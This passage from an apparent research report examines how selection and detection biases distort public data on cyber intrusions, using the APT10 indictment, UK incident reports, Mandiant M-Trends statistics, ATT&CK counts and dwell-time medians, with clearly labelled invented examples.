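The December 2018 charges concerned APT10, a Chinese hacking group that had spent years stealing from technology companies. FireEye had already described the group's malware in 2013. In April 2017 the consultancy PwC and the defence company BAE Systems published a longer report on its intrusions into managed service providers, which run other firms' computer systems and can therefore give a hacker access to many clients at once.

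PwC UK and BAE Systems' *Operation Cloud Hopper* judged it "highly likely" that the group was based in China. The evidence included working hours that fitted China's time zone and targets that matched Chinese interests. The report named no hackers and no government agency. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Sealed Indictment* (2018) named two men (Zhu Hua and Zhang Shilong), their employer in Tianjin, and the local bureau of the Ministry of State Security with which they allegedly worked. It also alleged intrusions from 2006 onwards, whereas the earliest date in the companies' report was December 2009.

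The indictment came 20 months after the PwC and BAE report and about five years after FireEye's. Some of the evidence dated from February 2007, when InfraGard, a partnership between the FBI and American businesses, published a list of web domains that the group was using. Nearly twelve years passed before the government publicly connected those domains to named people and a Chinese ministry. Such a long delay is unusual. EuRepoC dates most attributions to within four months of an incident's start, though some take 50 months or more. These figures leave out incidents nobody has yet attributed, so they understate the typical delay, for the same reason that the delays Oppenheimer studied look too short.

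The indictment also alleges that APT10 abandoned the domains soon after InfraGard published them, and switched to new malware and domains after a vendor's report in 2017. PwC and BAE had noticed the same reaction to FireEye's report. Publishing a case can help defenders for a while but then make the group's next intrusion harder to discover, so an agency that is quietly watching a group has good reason to let others publish first.

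Prosecutors named the government victims, such as two NASA centres and the US Navy, but no companies. They referred to a communications company as "Victim-1", for example, and to another firm only as "a mining company". One campaign hit more than 45 technology companies and government agencies in at least 12 American states. A later one, against service providers, reached victims in at least 12 countries.

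Journalists have named some of the companies that the indictment left anonymous. Reuters identified Hewlett Packard Enterprise and IBM when the indictment came out, and six more service providers the following June, including Fujitsu and Tata Consultancy Services. According to the Reuters story, carried by Carrier Management (2019), Reuters had also identified more than a dozen of the providers' clients, including the Swedish telecoms company Ericsson. Five of the eight providers declined to comment. According to Computing, the Wall Street Journal later added the service providers CGI and Tieto and clients such as Philips and Rio Tinto. All these names come from the service provider campaign. The technology companies in the older campaign remain anonymous in the indictment and in these news reports.

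Because the victims are anonymous, researchers cannot check whether "Victim-1" is already on another list, so the indictment is of little use for capture–recapture estimates. Hinck and Maurer also count it as one of 24 cases, although it covers dozens of intrusions. The 2014 charges against Chinese officers named companies, including Westinghouse and Alcoa, so prosecutors can name victims when they choose. But they withheld the names again in 2024, when they charged seven Chinese nationals over an alleged 14-year campaign. CRN's *MSP Cyberattacks Part Of US Accusations Against Chinese Group* reported that the victims included seven unnamed service providers.

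### American advisories and British incident reports

Technical advisories cover more recent activity than indictments and do not require a suspect. To check how well they reflect the attacks organisations suffer, a researcher needs a second source that no agency has selected for publication. Ali and Hicks (2026), in *On The Effectiveness of the UK NIS Regulations*, tried to obtain such a source in Britain.

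The Network and Information Systems (NIS) Regulations require British operators of essential services, such as hospitals, water companies and railways, to report incidents that significantly disrupt the service. The reports go to a separate regulator for each sector and then to GCHQ. GCHQ is exempt from freedom-of-information law, but most of the regulators are not. Starting in September 2025, Ali and Hicks sent 22 requests to regulators and related bodies about incidents in 2024. Some refused at first, and the last answers arrived in November.

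The regulators received 103 reports under the regulations, 30 of which concerned cybersecurity. Over a slightly different twelve months, the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), which is part of GCHQ and funded the study, handled 89 incidents that it rated significant or highly significant. Ali and Hicks infer that around two thirds of such incidents may not have reached the regulators. If the two periods were comparable, that would be a minimum, since some of the 30 reports might not concern any of the 89 incidents. However, the NCSC also helps organisations to which the regulations don't apply, so many of the missing incidents may not have been reportable.

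For their US data, Ali and Hicks used the advisories that CISA and allied agencies published in 2024. Of the 17 publications, 14 described real attacks. Five of these (36%) concerned espionage, five ransomware and four something else. In English hospitals and other health services, all five cyber incidents that met the reporting threshold were ransomware.

| | American and allied advisories | British incident reports |
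|---|---|---|
| Who decides what to include | The agencies | The law, as operators and regulators apply it |
| Entries for 2024 | 14 | 30 |
| Type of attack known | 14 | 16 |
| Described as espionage | 5 | 0 |

The difference between 36% and none doesn't establish that agencies favour espionage when they choose what to publish, though they may well do so. The British rules define a reportable incident mainly by disruption, which spies try to avoid, and the two sources select cases in opposite directions.

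An advisory about a ransomware gang may also summarise hundreds of attacks, whereas an incident report describes what happened to one victim. Even the British count mixes units, because five of the seven Scottish health reports came from one data breach at a supplier, SMS-Teknik. Ali and Hicks estimate that ransomware caused 83% to 92% of the reported cyberattacks on health services in Great Britain. Counting the five reports as one attack would lower that range to 75% to 88%.

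Regulators gave no type of attack for the other 14 British incidents. The drinking water inspectorate for England and Wales cited national security when it refused to describe its three. The transport department also withheld details of three, and officials in Northern Ireland, which had eight, said only that none was a direct attack on the reporting organisation. Officials would have more reason to withhold details of an incident caused by a state, so states' share of the incidents with a known type is probably lower than their share of all the incidents.

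Little of this applies directly to technology companies. The closest group in the study is digital service providers, a legal category that includes cloud services. They may have to report a loss of confidentiality if it affects more than 15,000 British users, even if their services keep running. A theft of source code that touched no user's data would normally not meet that threshold. These providers reported two cyber incidents in 2024, both through software flaws, and nobody said who was responsible.

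### Operations that Western governments don't announce

Western governments seldom reveal their own intrusions or those of their allies. Outsiders learned that the NSA had broken into Huawei only because Edward Snowden took the documents. Egloff notes that vendors, most of them Western, rarely report these intrusions either. The four countries' 77% share in the Council on Foreign Relations tracker is therefore a share of the intrusions that mostly Western sources have chosen to report. The 231 offensive operations in the leaked American budget for 2011 are a quarter as many as the tracker lists for all countries over twenty years, although the two sources don't count quite the same thing.

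Chinese and Russian agencies also publish accusations. In 2022, China's National Computer Virus Emergency Response Center and the security company Qihoo 360 accused the NSA of breaking into a university in Xi'an that does military research. In June 2023, Russia's security service, the FSB, accused American intelligence of spying through iPhones. The same day, Kaspersky announced that someone had infected its employees' iPhones, but it did not name a state.

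These bodies also choose cases to suit their governments. They have little interest in exposing Chinese or Russian hackers, and an accusation against the NSA helps Beijing answer American charges. But a researcher who discards all such reports as propaganda loses much of the available evidence about American operations. Kaspersky published technical details that other specialists could examine, whatever they thought of the FSB's claim. It makes more sense to judge each case by such evidence than by the accuser's nationality.

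### Does better evidence make a better sample?

Government cases often deserve more weight than vendor reports on the question of who carried out a particular intrusion, because the evidence behind them is stronger. Intelligence agencies can intercept messages and watch hackers at work, and prosecutors risk embarrassment if a case collapses in court. The APT10 indictment, for example, identified people and a ministry where vendors had inferred only a country.

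Defendants have seldom challenged the evidence in court, however. Police had arrested only 6% of the people in Hinck and Maurer's cases. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Two Chinese Hackers Associated With The Ministry Of State Security Charged* cautions that every fact in the indictment is an allegation. Public statements without charges often include little evidence.

Perfect evidence in every case would not make the cases typical, and a high standard of proof can make them less representative, because careless intruders leave more evidence. Suppose, with invented figures, that a careless group and a careful group each carry out 100 intrusions. Prosecutors gather enough evidence to charge 20 of the careless group's intrusions and 2 of the careful group's, and every charge is correct. The careless group then accounts for 91% of the charges, although it carried out half the intrusions.

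Suppose that vendors report 60 of the careless group's intrusions and 30 of the careful group's, but blame the wrong group one time in ten. They would attribute 57 of the 90 intrusions, or 63%, to the careless group. Nine of the 90 attributions would be wrong, but the careless group's share would be much closer to the true 50%.

The Congressional Research Service's *Cybersecurity* describes 30 campaigns that the US government has attributed to states and 30 attacks that it has attributed to criminals. All 60 attributions may be correct, but they don't show that states carry out half of all cyberattacks, because the list includes only cases that the government has attributed.

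## How misleading are counts of attackers' tactics?

A company choosing between more phishing training and better firewall protection will want to know whether intruders more often use phishing or attack firewalls. Published counts can rank these tactics wrongly even if they describe every case accurately. The size of the error depends on how much more likely intrusions using one tactic are to reach the public record than those using the other.

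### The arithmetic

The rule that connects the observed and true ratios of two tactics, A and B, is easiest to apply when percentages are written as odds, the number of A cases for each B case. If A makes up 75% of the two tactics' cases, the odds are 3.

observed odds of A = true odds of A × relative publication probability

The relative publication probability is A's publication probability divided by B's.

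Suppose, with invented figures, that intruders get into 50 companies by phishing and 50 through edge devices, which are firewalls, VPN gateways and similar appliances between a company's network and the internet. Each phishing case has a 30% chance of being made public, and each edge-device case has a 5% chance. On average, the public record will then contain 15 phishing cases and 2.5 edge-device cases, so phishing will appear to account for about 86% of the intrusions when it accounts for half.

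In practice, a researcher can only guess a range for the relative publication probability and divide the observed odds by each end of it. If phishing intrusions are between 2 and 12 times as likely to be published, observed odds of 6 correspond to true odds between 0.5 and 3. Phishing's true share could then be from 33% to 75%, so the researcher could not say whether it was the more common tactic.

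The next table repeats the calculation for other observed shares. Here B stands for all other tactics combined, and the researcher doesn't know whether A is more or less likely to be published than B.

| Observed share of tactic A | True share if the probabilities differ by up to a factor of 2 | True share if they differ by up to a factor of 5 |
|---|---|---|
| 6% | 3% to 11% | 1% to 24% |
| 32% | 19% to 48% | 9% to 70% |
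| 50% | 33% to 67% | 17% to 83% |
| 86% | 75% to 92% | 55% to 97% |

A factor of 5 is not extreme. It would arise if victims discovered half the intrusions of one kind and a tenth of those of another, and the two kinds did not differ at any later step.

### How a case gets into M-Trends

The best-known percentages for initial access vectors come from Mandiant, a security vendor owned by Google that has published annual statistics from its investigations since 2010. The latest edition, *M-Trends 2026* (2026), covers targeted attacks that Mandiant consultants spent more than 500,000 hours investigating during 2025. The percentages in its tables are consistent with a total of 412 investigations.

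These statistics avoid one of the largest sources of bias. Mandiant removes anything that would identify a client, so a company can appear in the totals without ever announcing its intrusion. Vendors' taste for novel cases matters less too, since a dull investigation counts as much as an exciting one. But three things still have to happen before an intrusion can affect the figures for vectors:

probability of being counted = P(discovered) × P(victim hires Mandiant | discovered) × P(vector identified | investigated)

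Criminals often reveal their own intrusions, which gets those cases past the first step. In 44% of the ransomware cases, the victim learned of the intrusion from the attacker, usually through a ransom demand, compared with 10% of other cases. Spies' intrusions enter the sample only if the victim or a third party notices them. The second step excludes companies that use another vendor or their own staff.

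Among the investigations in which Mandiant identified how the attacker got in, 32% began with the exploitation of a software flaw. Voice phishing, in which the attacker talks an employee into giving access, accounted for 11%. In 10% the attacker took over access that another group had already gained, and in 9% the attacker used stolen credentials such as passwords. E-mail phishing accounted for only 6%.

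These are averages over very different kinds of attack. Exploits accounted for 51% of identified vectors in Europe, the Middle East and Africa, but 28% in the Americas. They accounted for 27% in ransomware cases and 6% in intrusions into cloud services, where voice phishing was the most common vector at 23%. Mandiant gives no separate figures for espionage or for technology companies. High-tech firms were the largest group of victims, with 17% of investigations, or about 70 cases. If 16% of those were espionage, there would be about 11 such cases, and a percentage based on 11 cases could easily be wrong by 25 points by chance.

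The 16% figure is a guess taken from a different count. Mandiant sorts the groups it encounters by their apparent goal, and espionage groups rose from 8% in 2024 to 16% in 2025, while financially motivated groups fell from 55% to 41%. These are shares of groups, and one group may be behind many investigations. Mandiant also could not establish the goal of 37% of the 288 groups it observed in 2025, so the true share of espionage groups could be anywhere from 16% to 53%. The share may have risen because spies became more active, because victims caught more of them, or because more of their victims hired Mandiant.

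A change in the mix of cases can change each attack vector's share of the total, even if no attacker changes tactics. Suppose, with invented figures, that spies use exploits in 60% of their intrusions and everyone else in 30%. If spies' share of investigated intrusions rose from 8% to 16%, the share of investigated intrusions that used exploits would rise from about 32% to 35%.

The same reasoning shows that some trends are too large to explain this way. E-mail phishing fell from 14% of identified vectors in 2024 to 6% in 2025. Even if spies never used it, doubling their share of investigations would have lowered the figure only to about 13%, so attackers probably did use less e-mail phishing against Mandiant's clients. But they continued to deceive employees, since e-mail and voice phishing together still made up 17% of identified vectors.

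Comparing two sources gives a rough idea of how large the distortions can be. *Demystifying the Mythos or Disrupting Bugonomics?* (Pesoli, Errico and Cavallaro, 2026), a paper on AI and software flaws, uses both as baselines. In the 2025 breach report from the telecoms company Verizon, exploits accounted for 20% of breaches and stolen credentials for 22%. In Mandiant's figures for 2024, exploits accounted for 33% and stolen credentials for 16%. The ratio of exploits to stolen credentials is therefore about 0.9 in Verizon's figures and 2.1 in Mandiant's. Mandiant's ratio is about 2.3 times Verizon's.

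If both sources described the same attacks in the same terms, at least one would be wrong by a factor of 1.5 or more, because two smaller errors could not produce a 2.3-fold gap. Differences in definitions and victims surely explain some of the gap. But a planner who read only Verizon's figures would rank passwords slightly ahead of software flaws, while one who read only Mandiant's would rank flaws far ahead.

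### Intrusions with no known way in

The 32% figure for exploits leaves out every investigation in which Mandiant could not work out how the intruder got in. Help Net Security's *Attackers are handing off access in 22 seconds, Mandiant finds* included this qualification when giving the figure for voice phishing. But Kutscher (2026), a vice president at Mandiant Consulting, omitted it in a blog post launching the report, writing that exploits accounted for 32% "of intrusions".

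The 2026 edition does not give the share of investigations in which the vector was unknown. Mandiant's *M-Trends 2025* (2025) reported 34% for the year before. Mandiant thought such a high figure might indicate weaknesses in companies' logging and detection.

The 2026 edition also lists techniques as a share of all investigations, but the missing number can't be reliably calculated from this list, because cases are evidently classified differently in the two lists. Intruders exploited an internet-facing application in 27.7% of all investigations. If these were the same cases as the 32%, Mandiant would have identified the vector in 27.7 ÷ 32, or 87%, of investigations, leaving 13% unknown. The same division for voice phishing, 6.1 ÷ 11, leaves 45% unknown.

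If the unknown share in 2025 was again 34%, exploits would be confirmed in 32% of the other 66%, or 21% of all investigations. The full share depends on how many of the unexplained 34% also involved exploits.

| Assumption about the unexplained 34% | Exploits | Voice phishing | Stolen credentials | E-mail phishing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same mix as the explained cases | 32% | 11% | 9% | 6% |
| Half began with exploits, the rest like the explained cases | 44% | 9% | 7% | 5% |
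| Half began with stolen credentials, the rest like the explained cases | 27% | 9% | 24% | 5% |
| None began with the vector in this column | 21% | 7% | 6% | 4% |
| All began with the vector in this column | 55% | 41% | 40% | 38% |

The last row assigns all the unexplained cases to each vector in turn, so its figures can't all be true at once. It's very unlikely that all these cases began with e-mail phishing. But the third row is quite plausible, and in it stolen credentials are almost as common as exploits.

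The published percentages are correct for all investigations only if the unexplained cases resemble the explained ones, which is doubtful. Phishing e-mails tend to stay in somebody's mailbox, but an edge device may have so little storage that investigators find almost nothing to confirm that an attacker was there or exploited a flaw. In the longest espionage cases, the company often no longer has logs from the start of the intrusion. Espionage and intrusions through edge devices therefore probably make up a larger share of the unexplained third than of the explained two thirds.

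### Which way is each tactic biased?

E-mail phishing is comparatively easy to discover. Intruders often send the same message to many employees, any of whom may report it, and investigators can usually trace the intrusion back to the message. Mandiant's figures therefore probably overstate phishing's share relative to quieter methods. The direction of the bias is less clear in collections of public reports, because a vendor has little to gain from writing about an ordinary phishing e-mail.

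Most of what Mandiant describes under voice phishing is crime. In one campaign, callers persuaded employees to give an attacker's program access to their company's online business software, and the victims later received demands for money. A spy could make the same call and copy the same data without demanding money. The 11% is therefore weak evidence of how often states use the method, and their use of it could be common without appearing in the figures.

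The use of stolen credentials is hard to spot because an intruder who logs in with a real password looks like an employee. The tactic is also too familiar to interest vendors much. Both effects lower its share of the public record. Mandiant's classification may raise that share, however, because its stolen-credentials category typically includes incidents where the first sign of the attacker is a login with a valid password.

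Under that rule, an exploit can be counted as a stolen password. One Chinese-linked espionage group that Mandiant tracks broke into network devices, probably captured passwords there, and used them to log in to other systems. If such a device kept no record of the break-in, the login would be the first sign of the intruder. An investigator might then classify the case as stolen credentials, although it began with a flaw in the device.

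For edge devices, the bias depends on whether the flaw is already public. Before disclosure, a device's owner has little chance of noticing an intrusion. Afterwards, owners check their devices, and other attackers rush to use the flaw before everyone has installed the fix. Mandiant saw one group exploit a flaw in Palo Alto Networks firewalls before its disclosure in April 2024, and more than a dozen groups exploit it within two weeks afterwards. A count of intrusions through that flaw is likely to consist mainly of those by groups that began using it after disclosure.

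The flaws that intruders exploited most often in Mandiant's 2024 investigations were in security products, most of which sit at the edge of the network. In 2025 the top three were in business applications from SAP, Oracle and Microsoft. Despite this shift, spies remained interested in edge devices. During 2025 a Chinese espionage group exploited two zero-days in the same VPN product within three months.

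Zero-days are the hardest tactic to count. Intruders who have one can often avoid the mistakes that give others away, so victims discover fewer of these intrusions. Even after a discovery, investigators may never identify the flaw. Mandiant counts a case as an exploit only if the flaw has a number in CVE, the public catalogue of software flaws. An unidentified flaw has no number, so Mandiant would have to record the intrusion under another vector or leave it unexplained.

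Vendors' preference for novelty works in the other direction, because a zero-day makes a good report. The two effects multiply:

relative publication probability = relative chance of discovery × relative chance of a report after discovery

If victims are a third as likely to discover an intrusion when it uses a zero-day, and vendors are three times as likely to write about it, the two effects cancel and the count is accurate by chance. Nobody has measured either factor. If the first is between 0.1 and 0.5 and the second is between 1.5 and 5, their product is between 0.15 and 2.5, so the public record could understate zero-days nearly sevenfold or overstate them two and a half times.

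Yuldoshkhujaev and colleagues found zero-days in 24% of the 839 public reports that contained the relevant information. With these assumed factors, and treating each report as one intrusion, the true share would be between 11% and 68%. The public reports can't establish that vendors exaggerate the role of zero-days, though this common complaint may be right.

Mass attacks also skew the count. In 2025 criminals used one zero-day in Oracle's business software to steal data from many companies, and the malware from that campaign was the most common in Mandiant's investigations, found in about 3% of them. A spy who saves a zero-day for a single company adds at most one case, so the attackers who are least careful with their zero-days dominate counts of zero-day intrusions.

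### Why ATT&CK counts are not frequencies

Many reports describe tactics using the terms of ATT&CK, a catalogue of attackers' behaviour maintained by MITRE, an American non-profit. For each technique, it lists hacking groups and malicious programs known to use it. The shared vocabulary helps defenders compare reports, but it can also lead people to count the groups listed under each technique and treat the total as a measure of how often attackers use it.

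The catalogue cannot support that reading, because gaps in the public record carry over into it. MITRE's *Frequently Asked Questions* lists publicly available threat intelligence and incident reporting as its main source. MITRE also uses published research into new techniques because, it says, attackers often adopt them quickly.

The counts also use the wrong unit. MITRE (2019) explained in training slides that ATT&CK draws its examples of each technique from groups and software. A group that used a technique once therefore counts as much as a group that used it in a thousand intrusions. Suppose ten groups have each used technique A once, and two groups have each used technique B 500 times. Counting groups makes A look five times as common as B, although attackers have used B a hundred times as often.

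MITRE's Center for Threat-Informed Defense has tried to get closer to real frequencies by collecting sightings of techniques directly from vendors. It cautions that it is "limited to the data we were provided" and that taking data from vendors introduces biases, which it tried to reduce by using a diverse set of vendors. That helps if one vendor has unusual customers, but not if all the vendors' products miss the same techniques.

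Published rankings of attackers' techniques often disagree. Splunk's *Zoom. Enhance!* compared four sources, including M-Trends and CISA's alerts, and found that each was fairly consistent with itself but mostly not strongly consistent with the others. Some techniques appeared in the top twenty of at least three sources, which makes them reasonable priorities for a defender. This agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because easily detected techniques will tend to rank highly everywhere.

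The research firm Cyentia examined 22 public sources of ATT&CK statistics for its *Multi-Source Analysis of Top MITRE ATT&CK Techniques* (2023) and found that they differed greatly in what they could observe, what they measured and how they reported it. A third of all techniques appeared in none of the 22 during the period of the study. Coverage was also sparse for what attackers do before they break in, much of which happens where the victim can't see it. Cyentia warns that reported frequencies often differ because the data are not comparable.

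Academic surveys can add further selection bias. *MITRE ATT&CK Applications in Cybersecurity and The Way Forward* (2025) reviews 417 articles and uses them to identify "frequently employed" techniques. But how often a technique appears in articles depends partly on what researchers find interesting or have data about.

Mandiant's own list of techniques is better than most because it gives the percentage of investigations in which each technique appeared. For example, attackers ran commands or scripts in 45.9% of them. But investigators can count only techniques that left a trace. Intruders were found to have deleted or altered evidence in 24.8% of investigations, but that figure would miss anyone who did it perfectly, so the technique is harder to count when attackers are better at it.

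### What a single case can prove

Despite these problems, the public record can show that a tactic is possible, because one well-documented case proves that somebody has used it. The SolarWinds campaign showed that a state could reach thousands of companies through a software update, and it would have shown this however rare such attacks were.

Proof that attackers used a tactic depends on the quality of the investigation. iDefense first reported that Operation Aurora used PDF attachments, then withdrew the claim. A researcher who had listed the attachments as a proven tactic because of that report would no longer have had that proof.

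Counts can also serve as minimums. Pesoli and his co-authors report that Google tracked 90 zero-days that attackers exploited in 2025. If Google identified them correctly, attackers used at least 90 that year, however many more went undetected. Such attacks are therefore not confined to a handful of famous cases, though a company can't use the count to work out how likely it is to face one.

The absence of a tactic from the public record is only weak evidence that intruders don't use it. If each use of a tactic has a 1% chance of becoming public, intruders could use it 100 times and there would still be a 37% chance of no case becoming public.

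## Do published dwell times understate how long state intruders stay?

The most quoted dwell time is a poor guide to how long state intruders stay, because it mixes spies with criminals, many of whom reveal themselves to their victims. Mandiant's *M-Trends 2026 Report* (2026) gives a median of 14 days for all the intrusions Mandiant investigated in 2025, but 122 days for espionage. Intrusions that used BRICKSTORM, a program that gives intruders lasting access to network appliances, went unnoticed for an average of 393 days.

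The last two figures are hard to compare, because one is a median and the other an average. Five invented intrusions lasting 60, 90, 122, 193 and 1,500 days would have a median of 122 days and an average of 393, so a single very long case can account for the whole difference. BRICKSTORM intrusions still probably last longer than most spying. The program runs on devices that can't run ordinary security software, and Mandiant reports that it routinely survives restarts and attempts to remove it.

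The median was also 122 days for North Korean IT workers, who use false identities to get jobs at foreign companies and earn money for the regime. These workers have legitimate logins, so they have little need to hide their presence on the network.

### How the mix of cases moves the median

Ransomware gangs announce themselves to collect their money, so their dwell time is mostly the time they need to prepare. In 2024 the median for ransomware was six days, according to Mandiant's *M-Trends 2025 Report* (2025). It was five days when the attackers revealed the intrusion, but 29 days when the victims discovered it themselves. Dwell times seem to be short more because the attackers move quickly than because victims detect them quickly.

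Adding quickly discovered intrusions to a sample lowers the median dwell time even if nobody discovers spies any sooner. Suppose, with invented figures, that investigators handle 100 intrusions a year. Criminal intrusions last 0 to 30 days before discovery and spying intrusions last 60 to 180 days, with cases spread evenly over each range.

| Criminal cases | Spying cases | Median dwell time for all cases |
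|---|---|---|
| 45 | 55 | 71 days |
| 60 | 40 | 25 days |
| 80 | 20 | 19 days |

In 2020, ransomware rose from 14% of Mandiant's investigations to 25%, and the overall median dwell time fell from 56 days to 24, according to Urgent Communications' *Global dwell time drops as ransomware attacks accelerate*. Mandiant said ransomware had "undoubtedly" lowered the median, as Vumetric's *Breaches Detected Faster, But Ransomware Surge a Major Factor* (2021) reported. Urgent Communications' *Most initial infections in cyberattacks come via exploits, supply-chain compromises* reports that without the ransomware cases, the median fell from 45 days in 2020 to 36 in 2021. The overall median fell only from 24 days to 21 over the same period, so it understated both how long other intruders went unnoticed and how much that time had shortened.

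The median dwell time rose from 11 days to 14 in 2025, which Mandiant attributes largely to espionage and North Korean workers. Ransomware's share of investigations also fell, from 21% to 13%, according to Help Net Security. A rough calculation from Mandiant's 2024 figures suggests that this fall alone would have added about one day of the three-day increase.

### The long fall since 2011

Mandiant's median dwell times have fallen sharply since it began publishing them. The last column of this table includes cases in which the attackers told the victim about the intrusion.

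| Year | All cases | Victim discovered the intrusion | Somebody else told the victim |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2011 | 416 days | not given | not given |
| 2015 | 146 days | 56 days | 320 days |
| 2018 | 78 days | 50.5 days | 184 days |
| 2020 | 24 days | 12 days | 73 days |
| 2022 | 16 days | 13 days | 19 days |
| 2024 | 11 days | 10 days | 11 days |

Published dwell time fell thirtyfold, from 416 days in 2011 to 14 in 2025, but the two samples are very different. Mandiant's *M-Trends* for 2011 covered mainly economic espionage and crimes such as card data theft, in which the criminals also had reason to stay hidden. Outsiders had to tell 94% of the victims that they had been breached. Mandiant also investigated a record number of intrusions that were discovered when one company bought another, and some of these had probably gone unnoticed for a long time.

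If the 2011 cases were mostly espionage, the fairest modern comparison is with the 122-day median, and median dwell time fell about threefold. The drop would be larger if spies in 2011 stayed longer than the criminals in the same sample.

A change in the mix of groups can reverse a trend that holds within each of them, an effect called Simpson's paradox. Jardine (2017), in *Sometimes Three Rights Really Do Make a Wrong*, gives the example of American school-leavers' test scores. Students at the top, middle and bottom of their classes all improved slightly, but the average fell for years because weaker students made up a growing share of those taking the test. Jardine's simulations showed that online security could likewise seem to worsen overall while every group of users and devices became safer.

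The average dwell time can fall even when victims are taking longer to discover both crime and spying, if crime makes up a growing share of intrusions. Suppose that half of all intrusions are crimes discovered after 10 days and half are spying discovered after 200 days, for an average of 105 days. Later, crimes take 15 days to discover and spying takes 250, but crimes make up 90% of the total. The average falls to about 39 days.

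Mandiant's data suggest that at least part of the real fall in dwell times came from better detection. In 2018, 15% of all intrusions were discovered within a week. In 2024 the figure was 42% even without ransomware, so ransomware can't explain the whole change. But other quick crimes could explain the rest. In 11% of the 2024 cases, criminals stole data and demanded money without encrypting anything, and they too had to contact their victims.

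A better test leaves out the quick cases. Of the intrusions that lasted more than a month, 28% in 2018 and 20% in 2024 lasted more than a year. Adding crimes that are discovered within days would not change these shares. Victims therefore seem to have become somewhat faster at discovering long intrusions, unless the difference is due to chance or missing evidence of when the intrusions began.

Likewise, a rising median can be good news. In 2017 the median for Europe, the Middle East and Africa rose from 106 days to 175. Mandiant's Stuart McKenzie explained that investigators had uncovered more old intrusions, some active for several hundred days. Finding them was good for the victims, but "it increases the dwell time statistic", as Bisson (2018) quotes him. The median would have been lower if those intrusions had gone undetected.

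### Who makes the discovery

In 2024 the victims' own staff discovered 43% of the intrusions, with a median dwell time of 10 days. Outsiders such as the police and security vendors reported another 43%, after a median of 26 days. The attackers revealed the remaining 14%, after a median of 5 days.

In 2024, outsiders still took more than twice as long as victims to detect intrusions. This gap does not appear in the table above because the table's median of 11 days combines warnings from outsiders with ransom notes from attackers.

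For 2025, Help Net Security gives a median dwell time of 9 days when victims found the intrusion themselves and 25 days when an outside party notified them. It describes the 25 days as a rise from 11, but the 11-day figure included intrusions revealed by ransom notes. If the 25-day figure excludes those, it should be compared with the earlier median that also excludes them, which was 26 days, and the median barely changed.

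Outsiders can report only the intrusions that the victim has not already found, so their cases are harder to detect on average. The difference between the median dwell time of 26 days for these cases and 10 days for those that victims find themselves therefore does not show that a company can cut its dwell time by that much by monitoring its own network. If victims caught more of the easy cases, outsiders would be left with the hardest, and the median for outsiders' cases could rise even though victims were learning of intrusions sooner. Intrusions by state hackers who take care to avoid the victim's defences are likely to be among the harder cases. For example, the FBI had to tell DuPont about its second intrusion.

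### Intrusions that nobody has discovered

An intrusion has a dwell time only once somebody discovers it. The published median is therefore the median for discovered intrusions. Suppose that the undiscovered ones all last longer than the discovered ones. The median for all intrusions is then further up the list of discovered cases:

percentile among discovered cases = 50% ÷ share of intrusions discovered

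The next table applies this to Mandiant's 2024 investigations without ransomware. The shares discovered are invented.

| Share of intrusions discovered | Percentile among discovered cases | Median for all intrusions |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 50th | About two weeks |
| 80% | 62.5th | Just over a month |
| 60% | 83rd | Over five months |
| Under 50% | None | Longer than any discovered case |

Some undiscovered intruders leave quickly, so published dwell times do not necessarily understate how long intruders stay. An intruder who copies a company's source code in a weekend and never returns gives the victim little time to notice. Suppose the victim has a 0.5% chance each day of noticing an intruder who is present. It would notice about 5% of the intruders who stay for 10 days and 84% of those who stay for a year. Short visits would then be underrepresented in the published figures, making stays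 look longer than they are.

Undiscovered intrusions could bias published dwell times in either direction. State intruders who want a continuing supply of e-mail or designs have reason to stay, so the published median is probably too low for them. It may be too high for intruders who need only one theft, such as copying a finished AI model.

### The effect of growth

When intrusions are becoming more common, a year's discoveries include too few of the slow kind. Suppose that two kinds of intrusion are equally common, that victims discover one kind after 30 days and the other after 900, and that the number of both doubles every year. The quick discoveries made today are of intrusions that began a month ago, when they were 94% as frequent as now. The slow discoveries are of intrusions that began almost two and a half years ago, when they were only 18% as frequent. In general:

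relative number discovered today = (yearly growth factor)^(−delay in days ÷ 365)

The slow kind makes up 18 ÷ (18 + 94), or 16%, of this year's discoveries, although it accounts for half of all intrusions. The average dwell time is 170 days among these discoveries but 465 days among all intrusions. Every intrusion in this example is eventually discovered, and every date is correct.

The bias is smaller when growth is slower. If intrusions increased by 20% a year, the slow kind would make up 39% of discoveries. If intrusions became rarer, the slow kind would be over-represented. Nobody knows how fast state intrusions are increasing, so a researcher can't simply correct for the bias.

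Intrusions that use new tactics appear short for a related reason. If spies began using a tool two years ago, any intrusion with that tool that victims have discovered so far can have lasted two years at most. The tool's average dwell time is likely to rise for some years as victims discover longer intrusions, even if spies keep using it in the same way.

### When the start of an intrusion is lost

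To calculate a dwell time, investigators need to know when the intruder first got in. Many companies delete their logs after 90 days. For an intrusion of 393 days, the BRICKSTORM average, the surviving logs would cover only the last 23% of the stay. If investigators have no other evidence, they may date the start of the intrusion to the oldest surviving trace, which makes the recorded dwell time a minimum.

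Investigators can sometimes find older evidence, such as the date on a file the intruder left behind. They must do so fairly often, or the median dwell time for espionage could not be as high as 122 days. But Mandiant has found intruders falsifying file dates and clearing logs, and the appliances that BRICKSTORM infects have little storage for evidence.

Missing logs make the dwell time reported for espionage too low but hardly change Mandiant's overall median of 14 days. Suppose five espionage intrusions lasted 40, 100, 150, 300 and 700 days, but investigators can trace none of them back more than 90 days. They would record one stay of 40 days and four of 90, and the median would fall from 150 days to 90. The overall median would barely move, because an intrusion recorded as 90 days instead of 700 is still in the longer half of the list.

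Mandiant advises companies to keep logs for much longer and to store copies where an intruder can't erase them. If its clients follow this advice, recorded dwell times for espionage may rise simply because investigators can see further back.

### Why famous cases may exaggerate

An intruder who hides in a company for years makes a better story than one caught within a week, so press reports may overstate how long intruders stay. In a hypothetical set of 100 intrusions, 80 last three months and 20 last two years. If journalists report 5% of the shorter ones and 40% of the longer ones, newspaper readers will hear of 4 short intrusions and 8 long ones. They might conclude that two thirds of intruders stay for two years, when only a fifth do.

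Researchers also pick memorable examples. Sangari and Dallal, in *Correcting for Reporting Delays in Cyber Incidents*, cite an incident at Marriott that occurred in 2014 and became public in 2018. Eling, Ibragimov and Ning (2023), in *Time dynamics of cyber risk*, report that the median time from an incident to its first notice was only 33 days in a commercial database of 111,253 incidents. The average was 182 days, because a minority took very long to surface. These figures cover accidents and privacy violations as well as attacks, so they can't be used as dwell times for state intruders.

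An intrusion can become famous without lasting long. The 2023 theft of e-mail from Microsoft's cloud service had lasted only weeks when the State Department noticed it, while the SolarWinds campaign stayed secret for about nine months after the first tainted updates.

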